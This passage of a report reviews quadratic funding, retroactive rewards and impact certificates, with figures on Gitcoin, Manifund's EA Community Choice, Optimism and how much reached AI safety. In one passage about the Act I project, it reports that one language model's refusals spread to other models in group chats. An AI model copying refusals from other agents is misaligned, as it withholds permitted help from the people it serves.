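A project therefore earns a match only when donors with different interests give to it. Everyone who gave to project A belongs to A's own group, so pairing that group with another adds nothing to the match, because nobody outside it gave to A. The match depends entirely on which other projects A's donors support.

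The next table shows the match under each of the three formulas for a project that receives $1 from each of 100 accounts. Where the accounts also support another project, they give it $1 each. The matches are before scaling, so they are best compared within a column.

| Who the accounts belong to | Ordinary formula | Pairwise formula, M = $10 | Cluster matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, giving only to this project | $9,900 | $9,000 | $0 |
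| 100 strangers, giving only to this project | $9,900 | $9,000 | $0 |
| 100 people who all support the same second project | $9,900 | $8,250 | $0 |
| 100 people spread evenly over ten other projects | $9,900 | $8,932 | $450 |
| 100 people who each support a different other project | $9,900 | $9,000 | $4,950 |

Cluster matching completely stops the simple Sybil attack, but it treats a hundred strangers who came to support one project the same way it treats a hundred fake accounts.

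A more careful attacker can still get matching money. If each fake account also gives 10 cents to a different project, the match rises from nothing to $900, for an extra $10. Miller and colleagues abandoned an earlier version because such tiny gifts could make colluding donors look completely unrelated. The weights in the current version make this more expensive, but they say only that the rule reduces "some basic" forms of fraud. Gitcoin has since added a check for indirect links between donors.

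An even earlier version was stricter about groups. If all members of a group gave more, the match could grow only with the square root of the increase. But the groups on Gitcoin overlapped so much that the rule shrank almost every gift, and all projects ended up with similar amounts. Staff and grantees complained that they could not see how good projects were getting more than bad ones.

Some projects in GG23 got much smaller matches because of their mix of donors. SuperUI raised $250.45 from 79 people and got a match of $356, which is less than $5 per donor. ABI Ninja raised $79.68 from 41 people and got $5,298, or $129 per donor. dDevKit had the fifth-largest number of donors in its round but only the 22nd-largest match, after a campaign that had brought in many people new to Gitcoin. Gitcoin explained the results by saying that cluster matching favours donors from varied communities. These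 cases don't prove that the donors were honest, but neither SuperUI nor dDevKit could tell from the results what it had done wrong.

Gitcoin advised such projects to encourage their donors to also support other projects in the round. Donors who spread their money for this reason look more diverse than they are, which makes the match less informative.

### What the 2025 study measured

Miller and colleagues report that round managers chose cluster matching, or a blend of it with the ordinary formula, in 32 of the 38 rounds (84%) after its introduction. Those 32 rounds paid out about $4 million of a total of $4.5 million, or about 89%, which matches the adoption rate given in the paper's abstract.

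All eight volunteer managers interviewed thought the new rule distributed money better than ordinary quadratic funding. Five said it showed more clearly which projects would benefit their community. But four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One of them recalled that donors under the old rule were excited that a dollar might bring a project $100.

Another manager raised a problem that matters more for judging quality. People who have watched projects over several rounds may independently conclude that the same few are good, and cluster matching then gives their opinions less weight because they agree. A funder would normally want to give those opinions more weight, since independent judgements that agree are good evidence.

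The researchers also simulated 25 people in five groups deciding how much to give to a single project. Each person cared somewhat about the others, which makes ordinary quadratic funding overspend. Cluster matching produced at least as much total benefit as ordinary quadratic funding across the cases they tried, even when the groups did not reflect who cared about whom. The simulation had an unlimited pool and no competing projects, so it is weak evidence of how well the rule divides a fixed sum on Gitcoin.

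The study also doesn't report which projects gained or lost under cluster matching. Miller and colleagues could have run both formulas on the same donations, as the seventh-round comparison did for the pairwise rule, but the paper contains no such results. Its evidence that cluster matching is fairer comes from the interviews, the simulation and the managers' choices. The paper discloses that one of the researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the rule.

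### The October 2025 rounds

Gitcoin handed the quadratic funding in GG24 to Giveth, another donation platform. Giveth ran two rounds from 14 to 28 October, one for developer tools and one for data and shared technical standards (Giveth, 2025). Donors qualified for matching if they gave more than $1 and had either a Passport model score above 50 or more than 15 stamps. Giveth then applied cluster matching.

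| | Developer tools | Standards and data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pool | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Most that one project could receive | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Projects | 55 | 23 |
| Donors | 1,028 | 328 |
| Donations | $29,739 | $6,918 |

Donors supplied 11% of the money across the two rounds, and the sponsors supplied the rest. Gitcoin's retrospective counts 64 projects instead of 78, possibly because some took part in both rounds.

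Giveth's staff also searched by hand for fake accounts that had passed the identity check. They found some, but excluding them made no practical difference once they had applied cluster matching. This is the most direct evidence that the two defences work together, although it doesn't cover fake accounts that the manual search also missed.

Ten of the developer projects reached the $10,000 limit, so the cap determined how half of that round's matching money was distributed. Human Passport, with 604 donors, received the same match as DeVouch, a reputation tool with 29. If all the gifts had been the same size, the ordinary formula would have given Human Passport a match more than 400 times as large as DeVouch's. Human Passport's popularity is also hard to interpret, because it runs the identity check that donors had to pass before their gifts could be matched.

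The effect of cluster matching is easier to see in the other round, because none of its top five projects reached the cap. The Hypercerts Foundation received $10,312 in matching funds with 23 donors, slightly more than Superchain Eco received with 82. The five largest matches were each between $10,000 and $11,000 and together made up 53% of the pool.

### Whether the money went to good projects

Gitcoin's figures show who gave, how much they gave and how the formula divided the pool. They provide some evidence about fairness and resistance to fraud, but almost none about whether the funded projects were any good. Judged by these figures, a useless project with varied supporters would look more successful than a valuable one that only a few specialists understood.

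The organisers' impressions of GG24 were mixed. According to Gitcoin's case study, the operator of the standards and data round found that donors and expert evaluators largely agreed. But Gitcoin's overview says that money in the same round clustered around analytics and other visible tools, and that quadratic funding was less good at finding the underlying infrastructure. It concludes that the method alone is "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers". Much technical safety research is also invisible to the people it is meant to protect.

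Gitcoin has acted on this conclusion. In GG24 it put $350,000 into software tools through a method that combined prediction markets with about 500 judgements from 50 evaluators, and $200,000 through the quadratic round in the same field. The organisers of an earlier Gitcoin programme, which rewarded contributors to its own community, complained that well-known names with marketing reach could monopolise quadratic funding, so they preferred to fund individuals rather than projects.

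Gitcoin has also said that it could have made 100 to 300 times its money, depending on the assumptions, if it had invested in the standout projects from past rounds instead of giving them grants. This suggests that some grant recipients became very successful companies. But Gitcoin chose these projects with hindsight, and commercial success is a poor measure of a public good. The estimate also doesn't show whether the companies needed the grants.

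### Gitcoin money for AI safety

Gitcoin's published accounts of its recent batches describe no round for AI safety and no sizeable grant to an AI safety group. Small projects may have taken part in one of its many community-run rounds, but there is little record of any money they received.

The nearest large category is defensive technology. Buterin has argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration: speeding up technologies that protect people, such as encryption and vaccines, ahead of those that make attacks easier. In April, Owocki (2026) wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that nobody had built a systematic way to fund such work. On the same day, Owocki called for dedicated grant rounds in *d/acc Ecosystem* (2026).

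The privacy round in GG24 came closest. It had a budget of $150,000 and accepted 93 of 121 applications. Community donations came to about $13,000. The projects worked on cryptographic privacy tools, related research and education.

Gitcoin, the Ethereum Foundation and several other organisations have also funded AI4PG, a small AI programme. It offers grants of up to $10,000 each, and up to $150,000 in total, for research on using AI to improve decisions about funding public goods.

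## Quadratic funding for effective altruist and AI safety projects

The clearest test of quadratic funding near AI safety was EA Community Choice, which Manifund ran from 21 August to 3 September 2024. An anonymous donor provided $200,000 for projects that help people learn about effective altruism (EA), meet others in the movement or do more good. Participants received half of this as credits to donate, and the other half was the matching pool. Taking part was therefore free, unlike in Gitcoin's rounds, where donors spend their own money.

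### Credits, bonuses and checks

Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, published the rules in *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (Austin, 2024). Anyone in the community could claim $100 in credits by filling in a short form, plus $100 for each of the following:

- pledging to give 10% of their income to charity
- organising an EA group
- having at least 100 points on the EA Forum, where readers award points by voting on posts and comments
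- volunteering at certain conferences
- working full-time at an EA organisation or on an EA grant
- having done any of these things before 2022
- having opened a Manifund account before August 2024

Each person could claim at most $800. Austin said the bonuses recognised different ways of contributing to the movement. They also gave established members more influence, though the formula reduced this advantage. An $800 donation to a project added only 2.8 times as much as a $100 donation to the sum of square roots that determines the match.

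The credits went to whoever claimed first, and one person who missed out said they were gone within hours. The credits could cover 1,000 people without bonuses or 125 people with all of them. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants, but some may have given only their own money, which also counted towards the match. Manifund promised to divide the matching pool in proportion to each project's total under the quadratic formula.

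Eligibility checks were light. Austin planned to rely mostly on what people said about themselves, with quick checks that they existed. Manifund watched for duplicate sign-ups, and all donations were public. Austin suggested that a future round might require people to put in $10 of their own, which they would lose if they had lied.

Austin wanted to spread funding decisions among more people because a few grantmakers, such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made most of them, and he suspected that local knowledge was being lost. He said he chose quadratic funding partly for "getting people interested in weird funding mechanisms". The mechanism had a track record elsewhere, but few effective altruists had tried it.

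### Where the matching money went

Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account, whose transactions are public, paid $99,230 in matching money to 54 projects. Four of them received 64% of it.

| Project | What it does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and the event venue Lighthaven | $24,628 |
| Act I | Studies how language models behave in group conversations | $14,830 |
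| Connect For Animals | Runs a platform for people who want to end factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute | Teaches young people about factory farming | $10,071 |

Half of the 54 projects received less than $500. One outside gift was larger than any match. Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen gave $32,000 to one of the projects but does not name the project.

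The share that went to AI safety depends on how one classifies the projects. The estimate below classifies all 54 payments using each project's title and, where available, its one-line description on Manifund. A project counts as "clearly AI safety" if its main purpose is to reduce risks from AI through research, training, campaigning or public education.

| Group | Projects | Match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
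| Clearly AI safety | 11 | $18,940 | 19% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1 | $24,628 | 25% |
| Animal welfare | 14 | $38,827 | 39% |
| Partly about AI: the careers charity 80,000 Hours and two conferences on AI and animals | 3 | $4,595 | 5% |
| Everything else | 25 | $12,240 | 12% |

AI safety therefore received 19% of the matching money if Lightcone is not counted as AI safety, and 44% if it is. Lightcone is hard to classify because its forums and venue also serve other subjects. Manifund's *Science & technology* page tags it as technical AI safety, AI governance, forecasting and EA community. Counting half of its match gives 31%. These figures exclude the donations themselves, which may have been spread more evenly because the formula magnifies differences in the number of donors.

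Act I accounts for most of the lower figure. The other ten projects in that group shared $4,110, or 4% of the total. Among them, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, received $1,501, and a fellowship in interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) received $575.

Act I put people and several language models in the same chat channels and let them choose whom to talk to. According to Manifund's *Act I* page, one model's refusals spread to others, and some models took on the personalities of those around them. The Cooperative AI Foundation had turned the project down, so the round may have funded good work that a specialist funder had missed. One donor thought existing institutions would not do this research well, but found the project's results hard to follow and asked for better write-ups. Several others said they enjoyed the conversations the project posted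 on Twitter, which one called "literally the most entertaining content on twitter". The matching formula treated a gift from someone who enjoyed the posts the same as one from someone who had assessed the research.

The organisers had partly asked donors to reward popularity. Austin advised people to give according to how much value they had already got from a project, which favours a forum that thousands of people read over an obscure technical result, however useful the result is. The round was also for community projects in general, so the totals are weak evidence of how the same donors would divide money meant only for AI safety.

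### How two donors spent $600

*Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* (Arepo, 2024) gives the most detailed account by a participant. Arepo, an EA Forum user, claimed $600 and decided how to allocate it with his partner, who had been too late to claim anything. Over three evenings, they separately marked every project on the list yes, no or maybe, then compared notes and were surprised by how often they disagreed.

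They gave $100 each to three projects, $40 or $50 each to five more and $10 each to another nine. They spread the money out partly because of the match, but mostly to signal support for more projects. At most $60 went to AI safety: $40 for an office for researchers in Serbia, $10 for the interpretability fellowship and $10 for a coworking space in Chile that also served other EA projects.

Arepo wanted a concrete plan, some idea of what would make people stop, and evidence that they had already worked on their project for at least a few months. He found that the animal welfare proposals usually had experienced teams, near-term goals and clear next steps, while the AI proposals tended to lack some or all of these. He said he was comparatively sceptical about AI as a unique threat to humanity, which may have made him a harsher judge.

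Arepo suggested that work on the long-term future might attract people with more conviction than practical ability, or that the better AI projects might already have funding from elsewhere. A commenter, Jonas Hallgren, suggested a third explanation, that AI safety is a younger field with fewer experienced people and less obvious next steps. Arepo was not persuaded, because proposals for building the EA community were no worse than the AI ones despite having had far less funding.

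If the better projects did already have funding, a small community round will mostly receive proposals that larger funders have rejected or never considered. Donors can still do good by finding the strong projects among them, but that takes more skill than choosing from the whole field. Preferring concrete plans is sensible when donors have little time, but it disadvantages exploratory research, whose next steps depend on what the researchers find.

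The pair also misunderstood at least one applicant. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities requested money for particular projects, Arepo assumed these were its least important ones, because it would otherwise have funded them from its main budget. Henri Thunberg, who had helped choose the projects, replied that the organisation had little unrestricted money and had picked small requests that suited the round. Arepo accepted this and said that he and probably many others had made quick decisions with little information. A foundation's staff could have asked the organisation about its choice of projects by email.

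Other donors did not give on the basis of expected impact alone. A commenter called Jason, who used money he already had on Manifund, wrote under Austin's announcement that he had cared more than he expected about encouraging people. He sometimes gave so that a volunteer project far from the movement's main centres would get at least something. That is a reasonable use of a few hundred dollars, but a gift therefore did not always reflect the donor's estimate of how much good the project would do.

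### Collusion, self-donation and strategic giving

Before the round opened, Lorenzo Buonanno asked what would stop people from colluding or creating 100 accounts. Austin replied that he trusted the community, that the sums were small and that nobody could withdraw the credits for themselves. Manifund could also change the rules if people exploited them. He agreed that collusion was a weakness of quadratic funding, mentioned Buterin's pairwise formula as a possible remedy and said he was open to another method next time.

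Jason pointed out that people might not realise what counts as cheating. Trading votes is lucrative under this formula, though it seems harmless to many people. If a project has ten gifts of $100, including one from its organiser, another dollar from the organiser raises its total before scaling by about $10, while a dollar from someone new raises it by $201. Two organisers who swap token gifts can therefore both gain at the expense of everyone else. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who also makes grants through Manifund, had assumed that such swaps were basically fine if each person cared somewhat about the other's project. Both he and Jason wanted clear rules.

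The rules allowed people to donate to their own projects if they disclosed it in a comment. Arepo saw only a handful of people do this, but they gave themselves everything. He thought this turned the round into a "goldrush" and destroyed the information it was meant to produce. His partner minded more when the project was a single person than when members supported a group that had helped them. With a one-person project, the donor could end up with the money after all, which weakens Austin's point about withdrawals. The formula gives little matching money to a single large gift, but the project still keeps the $600.

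Austin called quadratic funding "theoretically optimal". A reader of the version Manifund posted on LessWrong doubted that this applied and gave an example with two donors and three charities. One donor values a dollar for charity A at 1, for B at 0.9 and for C at nothing. The other donor's values for A and C are reversed. If both support B, each dollar produces 1.8 units of value between them. But each does better by switching to their favourite, whatever the other does, and if both switch, each dollar produces only 1 unit.

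The proof that quadratic funding is efficient does not cover this round, because it relies on donors weighing each gift against keeping the money, and these donors could not keep it. Their credits had no other use, so their allocations show only which projects they preferred. The round was closer to a vote on how to divide a fixed sum.

Donors also could not vote against a project they considered harmful. Manifund was inclined to leave out negative votes because it thought they would add complexity and cause quarrels. One commenter under Manifund's announcement called this irresponsible, since some projects might contribute to catastrophic risks. Jason replied that a few people with a grudge could use small negative donations to defund someone.

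Patrick Gruban worried that, because the donor was anonymous, recipients had to rely on Manifund's judgement about where the money came from. Austin said the donor was a committed effective altruist he respected, and not FTX. Jason thought few charities would investigate the source of a gift under $10,000 anyway.

### No second round

Austin had said that a good turnout would make Manifund keener to repeat the round and might attract larger donors. Manifund has not repeated it; in July 2026, its list of past rounds still showed only one. After the round, Manifund promised a write-up "to come, someday", but does not seem to have published one or given a reason for stopping.

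Lack of money is a more plausible reason the round wasn't repeated than lack of interest from participants, given how fast the credits went. Austin thought a round needed a pool of at least $100,000 to be worth running and that small donors were unlikely to supply it, so a repeat would have needed another large donor. Without a follow-up, nobody can say whether the projects with the most support achieved more than the others.

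### The LessWrong annual review

Since 2019, LessWrong has used quadratic voting to evaluate posts, many of them about AI alignment. Each December, its users start to review posts from the previous calendar year. They nominate posts, write reviews and then vote for or against posts using a limited budget of points. Each additional vote on the same post uses more points than the last. Austin cited the review as a case where quadratic voting "produces pretty good results", but he gave no measure of this.

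The voters have an easier job than Manifund's donors did. They can read all of the work they are judging and skip posts they do not know. By the time they vote, other people have had a year to find mistakes in the work or build on it. Someone reading a funding proposal has to guess whether the team will do what it promises, whether the result will be good, and whether another funder would have paid for it anyway.

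A funder also needs to know what a project would achieve with more money, which can be very different from how good the project is. A donor might have benefited greatly from LessWrong and still not know what Lightcone would do with another $24,628. Readers ranking old posts don't face this problem, because the posts already exist. They also have less reason to cheat when the main prize is a place in a ranking.

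Even so, a year is often too short to judge safety research, and voters may all make the same mistake. A ranking of old posts also does not fund new work. A funder would still have to reward the authors for those posts or bet that they would do equally good work again.

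## Retroactive rewards voted by blockchain communities

Optimism, a network that handles Ethereum transactions at lower cost, has let its members award money, whereas LessWrong's voters mostly award places in a ranking. Between 2021 and 2025, Optimism made more than 1,200 awards to projects that had already helped the network or Ethereum in general.

In a 2021 proposal, Buterin argued for rewarding past work because "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful," though he acknowledged that people may still disagree about the past. The plan also relied on some developers starting work without a grant because they expected useful work to be rewarded. Others could raise money early by selling a share of the expected reward, which P2P Foundation's *Optimism* describes as part of the design from the start. The programme could therefore fail to bring about any new work even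 if voters judged past work well.

### Where the money comes from

Optimism's developers originally pledged to fund the rewards with their profits from sequencing, which is ordering transactions for a fee. Since the second round, the rewards have come from Optimism's own token, OP. Optimism reserved 859 million OP, a fifth of the total supply, for retroactive funding. It had committed 81.4 million of them by August 2026, according to Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026).

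Issuing a token costs almost nothing, but recipients who sell their OP tend to push down its price, so other holders bear the cost of the rewards. The rewards are worth only what buyers will pay for the tokens. Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF 3* values the 30 million OP of the largest round at about $90 million, or $3 per token. A charity with no token of its own would need a donor to put up the money.

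### How a round works

The first six rounds followed much the same steps:

1. Projects apply and describe what they have already done. In the second round, somebody first had to nominate them, though many nominated themselves.
2. Reviewers remove spam and ineligible applications. In the third round they excluded 967.
3. Selected members, known as badgeholders, vote on the rewards. Each has equal voting power. For the second round, Optimism's foundation chose 21 of them and token holders elected 10. Another 14 had voted in the first round, and these three groups nominated the rest.
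4. A formula combines the ballots and gives each project a share of the budget.
5. Optimism pays the projects in OP.

| Round | Voting or payment | Amount | Voters | Projects paid | What people voted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2021 | $1m | 22 | 58 | Projects |
| 2 | March 2023 | 10m OP | 69 | 195 | Projects |
| 3 | November–December 2023 | 30m OP | 145 | 501 | Projects |
| 4 | 2024 | 10m OP | 108 | 230 | Metrics |
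| 5 | 2024 | 8m OP | 111 | 79 | Projects in one category |
| 6 | 2024 | 2.4m OP | 138 | not published | Projects in one category |
| Season 7, applications | 2025 | 6.6m OP in five of six months | not published | 200 | Formulas |
| Season 7, developer tools | 2025 | 6.6m OP of a possible 8m | not published | not published | Formulas |

The figures for the first round come from *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), and those for developer tools from *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*. The second source gives higher voter numbers for several rounds, apparently because it counts everyone entitled to vote.

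### Turning ballots into payments

Optimism kept changing the formula for dividing rewards. Round 1 used quadratic voting, so a project's share depended on the sum of the square roots of the credits each voter gave it. Round 2 added up the amounts on the ballots. Each of the 69 voters controlled about 145,000 OP. A project needed only one supporter to get paid, and all 195 projects received funding.

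Round 3 used the median of the amounts given by those who voted for a project, and paid nothing to projects with fewer than 17 voters. A median limits the influence of any one extreme ballot, but opponents can lower a project's reward while appearing to support it, by voting to give it a tiny amount. Suppose five people vote to give a project 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 OP. Ignoring the minimum number of voters, the median is 30,000 OP. If four opponents each vote to give it 1 OP, the median falls to 10,000 OP, which cuts the reward by two-thirds.

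*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack and another on quadratic voting. If two voters each put 100 credits into their own favourite project, each project gets 10 votes. If each voter instead agrees to put 50 credits into each project, both projects get about 14 votes.

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that under every formula Optimism used in its first four rounds, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting dishonestly. In an example using the Round 2 formula, with two voters and two projects, one voter wants project A to get 75% of the budget and the other wants it to get nothing. If both vote honestly, A gets 37.5%. If the first voter asks for 100% instead, A gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wants.

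Briman and colleagues recommend a formula that mixes artificial votes with the real ones and then takes medians. In their simulations, it was harder to manipulate than the other formulas but ranked third for accuracy, behind those of Rounds 1 and 2. The accuracy test measured how well each formula recovered a shared opinion that the researchers had built into the simulated ballots. It cannot show whether real voters' shared opinion is correct.

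### Too many projects to judge

Round 3 had 643 projects and 145 voters. The median voter spent 16 hours on the whole process (Cuesta Cañada, 2024, *RetroPGF 3*). A voter who spent that long and looked at every project would have had about 90 seconds for each.

Most voters chose which projects to look at, and some chose mainly those they already knew and liked. Applicants lobbied for votes because an unfamiliar project could fall short of the 17-vote minimum and get nothing. In a small, unrepresentative poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Several participants complained that the process was a popularity contest. Voters could also publish lists of recommended projects, and a handful used these lists to promote their own projects.

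The payments depended little on a project's size. Protocol Guild, which shares money among Ethereum's core developers, received the largest reward, 660,000 OP. That was about 6,000 OP for each of the more than 100 people who shared it. The 112 people who applied as individuals received about 15,000 OP each.

Optimism was also unhappy that so little went to the applications that brought it the most revenue. The top 20% by fees received only 5% of the rewards. This does not prove that the voters chose badly, but Optimism wanted rewards to follow measurable benefits to its network. The voters were also overworked and wanted fewer decisions to make.

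### Voting on metrics

In Round 4, which covered applications running on Optimism and related networks, people voted on how much weight to give each of 16 metrics instead of voting on projects. The metrics included the fees an application generated and the number of new users it brought in. A formula then calculated the rewards.

Carl Cervone reports in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* that the median voter used five metrics. Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which supplied data for the programme and received rewards from it. Open Source Observer later built the formulas for Season 7, so its favourable findings about metrics deserve some caution.

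The new method spread the money much less evenly. A project at the top 10% mark received nine times as much as the median project, compared with just over twice as much in Round 3. Voters found the work easier and generally thought the leading projects got fair rewards.

The voters still had to decide what counted as useful, and they disagreed. About a quarter of them cared mainly about fees. If everyone had voted as they did, a project at the 90th percentile would have received 16 times as much as the median project. About a fifth preferred metrics that compressed the differences between projects, and if everyone had voted like them, the same project would have received six times the median.

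Metrics also favoured what was easy to count. In a survey of 38 people before the vote, 39% wanted to reward the quality of network activity and 16% its growth. On the ballots, however, growth metrics received 41% of the weight and quality metrics only 9%. The survey respondents may not have been typical, but Cervone also suggests that the quality metrics were weak. New kinds of project also did badly because the metrics did not yet fit them.

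A project can try to raise its score without becoming more useful, for example by generating pointless transactions. Cervone thought that the number of "trusted" monthly users, which is meant to exclude fake accounts, was among the hardest metrics to inflate. It was also the metric most closely related to the final rewards. Cervone did not test whether any project had manipulated its figures.

### Experts, newcomers and split applications

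Rounds 5 and 6 returned to votes on projects, but each voter judged only 20 to 30 projects in a single category. Round 5 covered the software Optimism runs on. Of the 111 voters, 56 counted as experts, most because of their record on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, Cervone found that the experts largely agreed on which projects were best but not on how much they deserved. The other voters agreed less about the best projects and spread their money more evenly. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum, would have received 146,000 OP more than the 235,000 it got. About 80% of respondents to a later survey preferred the experts' choices.

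Of the three categories, research and development had the most even payments, and experts and non-experts voted most alike there. Cervone had expected a few projects to dominate the category, because breakthroughs are rare and valuable. Cervone took these results to mean that voters, perhaps including the experts, had trouble telling the projects apart.

Four out of five voters in Round 5 gave something to every project in their category. This made it profitable to split a project into several applications. Upnode received 285,000 OP for three applications, up from 62,000 in Round 3, although the budget had shrunk by almost three-quarters. Protocol Guild applied as a single project, and its reward fell from 663,000 OP to 223,000.

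Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more. In a rough example from the discussion under the post, voters tend to give a small project 1% or 2% of the budget and a large one only 3% to 5%, so a large project might get 5% to 10% by posing as five small ones.

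Using the median vote makes this worse because it discounts the large amounts that a few voters give a project. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* explains that formulas that allow larger differences between rewards carry more information but are easier to attack.

The design of the ballot may matter as much as the formula. In Round 6, which rewarded work on Optimism's own governance, the voting software defaulted to a steep distribution. Only 12% of voters then gave money to every project in their category, down from 80%, though voters may also have learned from the previous round.

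Visible work still had an advantage. Open Source Observer received 88,000 OP for its reports and analysis but 36,000 OP for the data systems behind them. Cervone (2024), in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, calls the data systems a much larger effort. This is the organisation's view of its own work, but it had little reason to question its larger award unless it believed that the data systems took more effort.

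Other networks that copied the method had similar trouble. Filecoin, a data-storage network, paid 1.055 million of its tokens to nearly 200 projects over three rounds. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) reports that 92% of the money in Filecoin's second round went to returning applicants. Those applicants may have done the best work, but voters may also have rewarded names they recognised. Optimism's use of metrics seems to have left more room for newcomers. Only about a third of the applications it funded in Season 7 had also received money in Round 4.

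### Did the promise of rewards lead to new work?

There is little evidence that the prospect of retroactive rewards motivates people to do the work. After Round 2, Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) reported that many recipients were surprised by their rewards. People who did not expect a reward cannot have been working for it, and the report concluded that the incentive had not yet taken hold.

In the same round, Optimism offered rewards to individual contributors to an Ethereum upgrade, and some developers feared that the incentive would work badly. One asked whether to choose future tasks based on what interested Optimism. Another thought such detailed rewards would encourage people to do visible, popular work.

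The fullest study, Cervone's *Part 2*, covers the applications in Season 7, which received monthly payments. Between January and June 2025, users' deposits in these projects rose by $800 million, or 21%, and transactions rose by 29%. But two large projects accounted for all of the growth in deposits, and deposits in the rest fell by $235 million. Some of the added deposits probably also came from unfunded projects on the same networks.

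The study had no control group, and many of the projects were receiving other subsidies. Cervone suggested a better test: paying a random half of the projects that only just qualify and comparing them with the other half.

Cervone also reported on interviews with dozens of developers. Growing teams often said the money helped determine whether they could hire or continue with a promising product, while well-established teams said it did not change their plans. About two-thirds of the rewards went to projects with more than a year of activity on these networks, so much of the money may have gone to teams that would have done the same work anyway.

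### How community voting ended

In Season 7, members voted on complete formulas for calculating rewards. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* says many voters found the choice too abstract and picked the formula that was best for their favourite projects. This brought back the favouritism that metrics were supposed to reduce. Optimism decided that Open Source Observer would maintain the formulas under the foundation's supervision, and members would vote only on budgets and the kinds of work to reward.

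Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* then recommended cutting the budget from 16 million OP to 5 million. It cited difficult market conditions as one reason and said the programme still had to demonstrate its long-term effectiveness. Optimism's *S8 Retro Funding Missions* (2025) set out plans to spend the money, but according to the later budget update, no new round began after Season 7.

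The accounts fit this, since Rounds 2 to 6 and the full Season 7 budget add up to 76.4 million OP, close to the 76.3 million that had entered circulation by August 2026. The remaining 5 million or so of the 81.4 million total matches the Season 8 budget.

Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) explains that letting the community allocate money no longer suited its strategy, which now centres on business customers. The foundation planned to propose other uses for about 775 million OP reserved for retroactive rewards. In August, Optimism still listed the tokens for that purpose but forecast no payments before May 2027.

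This makes the promise of a later reward less credible to anyone who might work for one. Developers who began work in 2025 could do everything Optimism had asked for and still find no round in which to claim payment. A funder can reduce this risk by setting money aside under a binding commitment, but not by holding a reserve that it can reassign.

### Selected members or token holders

Optimism was unusual in giving each selected member an equal vote on rewards. In Round 4, each of the 108 voters had less than 1% of the total voting power. Yu and colleagues note that most DAOs instead use some form of token voting, which gives more votes to people who hold more tokens. This can let the wealthy take control, and turnout is often low.

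Optimism's own token, OP, shows how concentrated such votes can be. By the budget update's figures, early contributors and investors had received 62% of the OP in circulation by August 2026, while users had received 12% through free distributions. Some recipients will have sold their tokens, and not everyone votes, but a vote weighted by OP would still have given company insiders and investors far more influence than the members who judged the retroactive rounds.

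VitaDAO uses token voting to fund research on ageing. Holders of its VITA token vote on which projects to support, and each token carries one vote. An investor with 1,000 times as many tokens as a biologist has 1,000 times as many votes, whatever either of them knows about ageing. Token holders have a financial reason to want the DAO to succeed, but this favours research that might raise the value of their tokens, and much AI safety research would earn its funders nothing.

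Token voting has the practical advantage that organisers do not need to check voters' identities, because a person who splits 1,000 tokens among 100 accounts still has 1,000 votes. If each member has one vote instead, somebody must choose the members, and whoever does so has power over the result. At Optimism, the foundation chose many of the early voters, set the subject of each round and finally stopped the programme.

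### Deep Funding and the 2026 DAO fund

Buterin has since proposed Deep Funding, which tries to cover many projects with few human judgements. Competing AI models estimate how much each project has contributed to a shared result. Human jurors compare a sample of the projects, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine how to divide the money among all the projects. If jurors say that one software library has been three times as valuable as another, a model that gave them 3% and 1% of the credit fits better than one that gave them 2% each.

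A thousand projects form almost 500,000 pairs, so a jury that compared 500 pairs would cover about 0.1% of them. The method depends on the models being right about the rest. If jurors overrate famous projects, the models that share this bias will win. Jurors also have to say how much more valuable one project is than another, and Open Source Observer found that people are bad at this.

The other new design uses ether from the original DAO, called The DAO, which raised money from the public in 2016 and failed after a hacker took about a third of it. Gitcoin describes a revival that stakes more than 75,000 ether, locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for an income. At a return of 3% a year, this would produce about 2,250 ether annually without using up the original sum. The fund plans to distribute money through quadratic funding, retroactive grants and ranked voting.

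Published accounts of these programmes show no payments for AI safety work. Optimism's rules limited rewards to work that benefited its own network or Ethereum. The new DAO fund is for Ethereum's security, and Deep Funding has so far focused on the open-source software that Ethereum depends on.

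## How impact certificates work

Everyone Optimism rewarded had to fund the work some other way first. An impact certificate is a tradable share in any reward a project later receives. A researcher can sell one to raise money before starting, and the buyer then waits for the reward and bears the risk that it may never come.

### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in *Certificates of impact* (2014). Anyone who does something good can declare that they own a certificate for it, which they can keep, divide or sell. Participants treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the good deed. A philanthropist who would spend $100 to bring about a result should be just as willing to pay $100 for its certificate.

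A buyer who pays before the work starts is in effect making a grant, and one who pays afterwards is awarding a prize. Investors can also fund the work in exchange for the certificate and resell it later. In one of Christiano's examples, investors finance a malaria vaccine, receive the certificate from its developers and sell it to a philanthropist if the vaccine works.

Christiano also saw a drawback. If everyone in a field used certificates, the same amount of good would tend to sell for the same price, even when some people could do it very cheaply or would have done it anyway. For example, some physicists' ordinary research happens to help cosmologists, so cosmology funders would pay for results they would otherwise have got for free. Christiano guessed that the system would still be worthwhile because so many cheap opportunities go unused.

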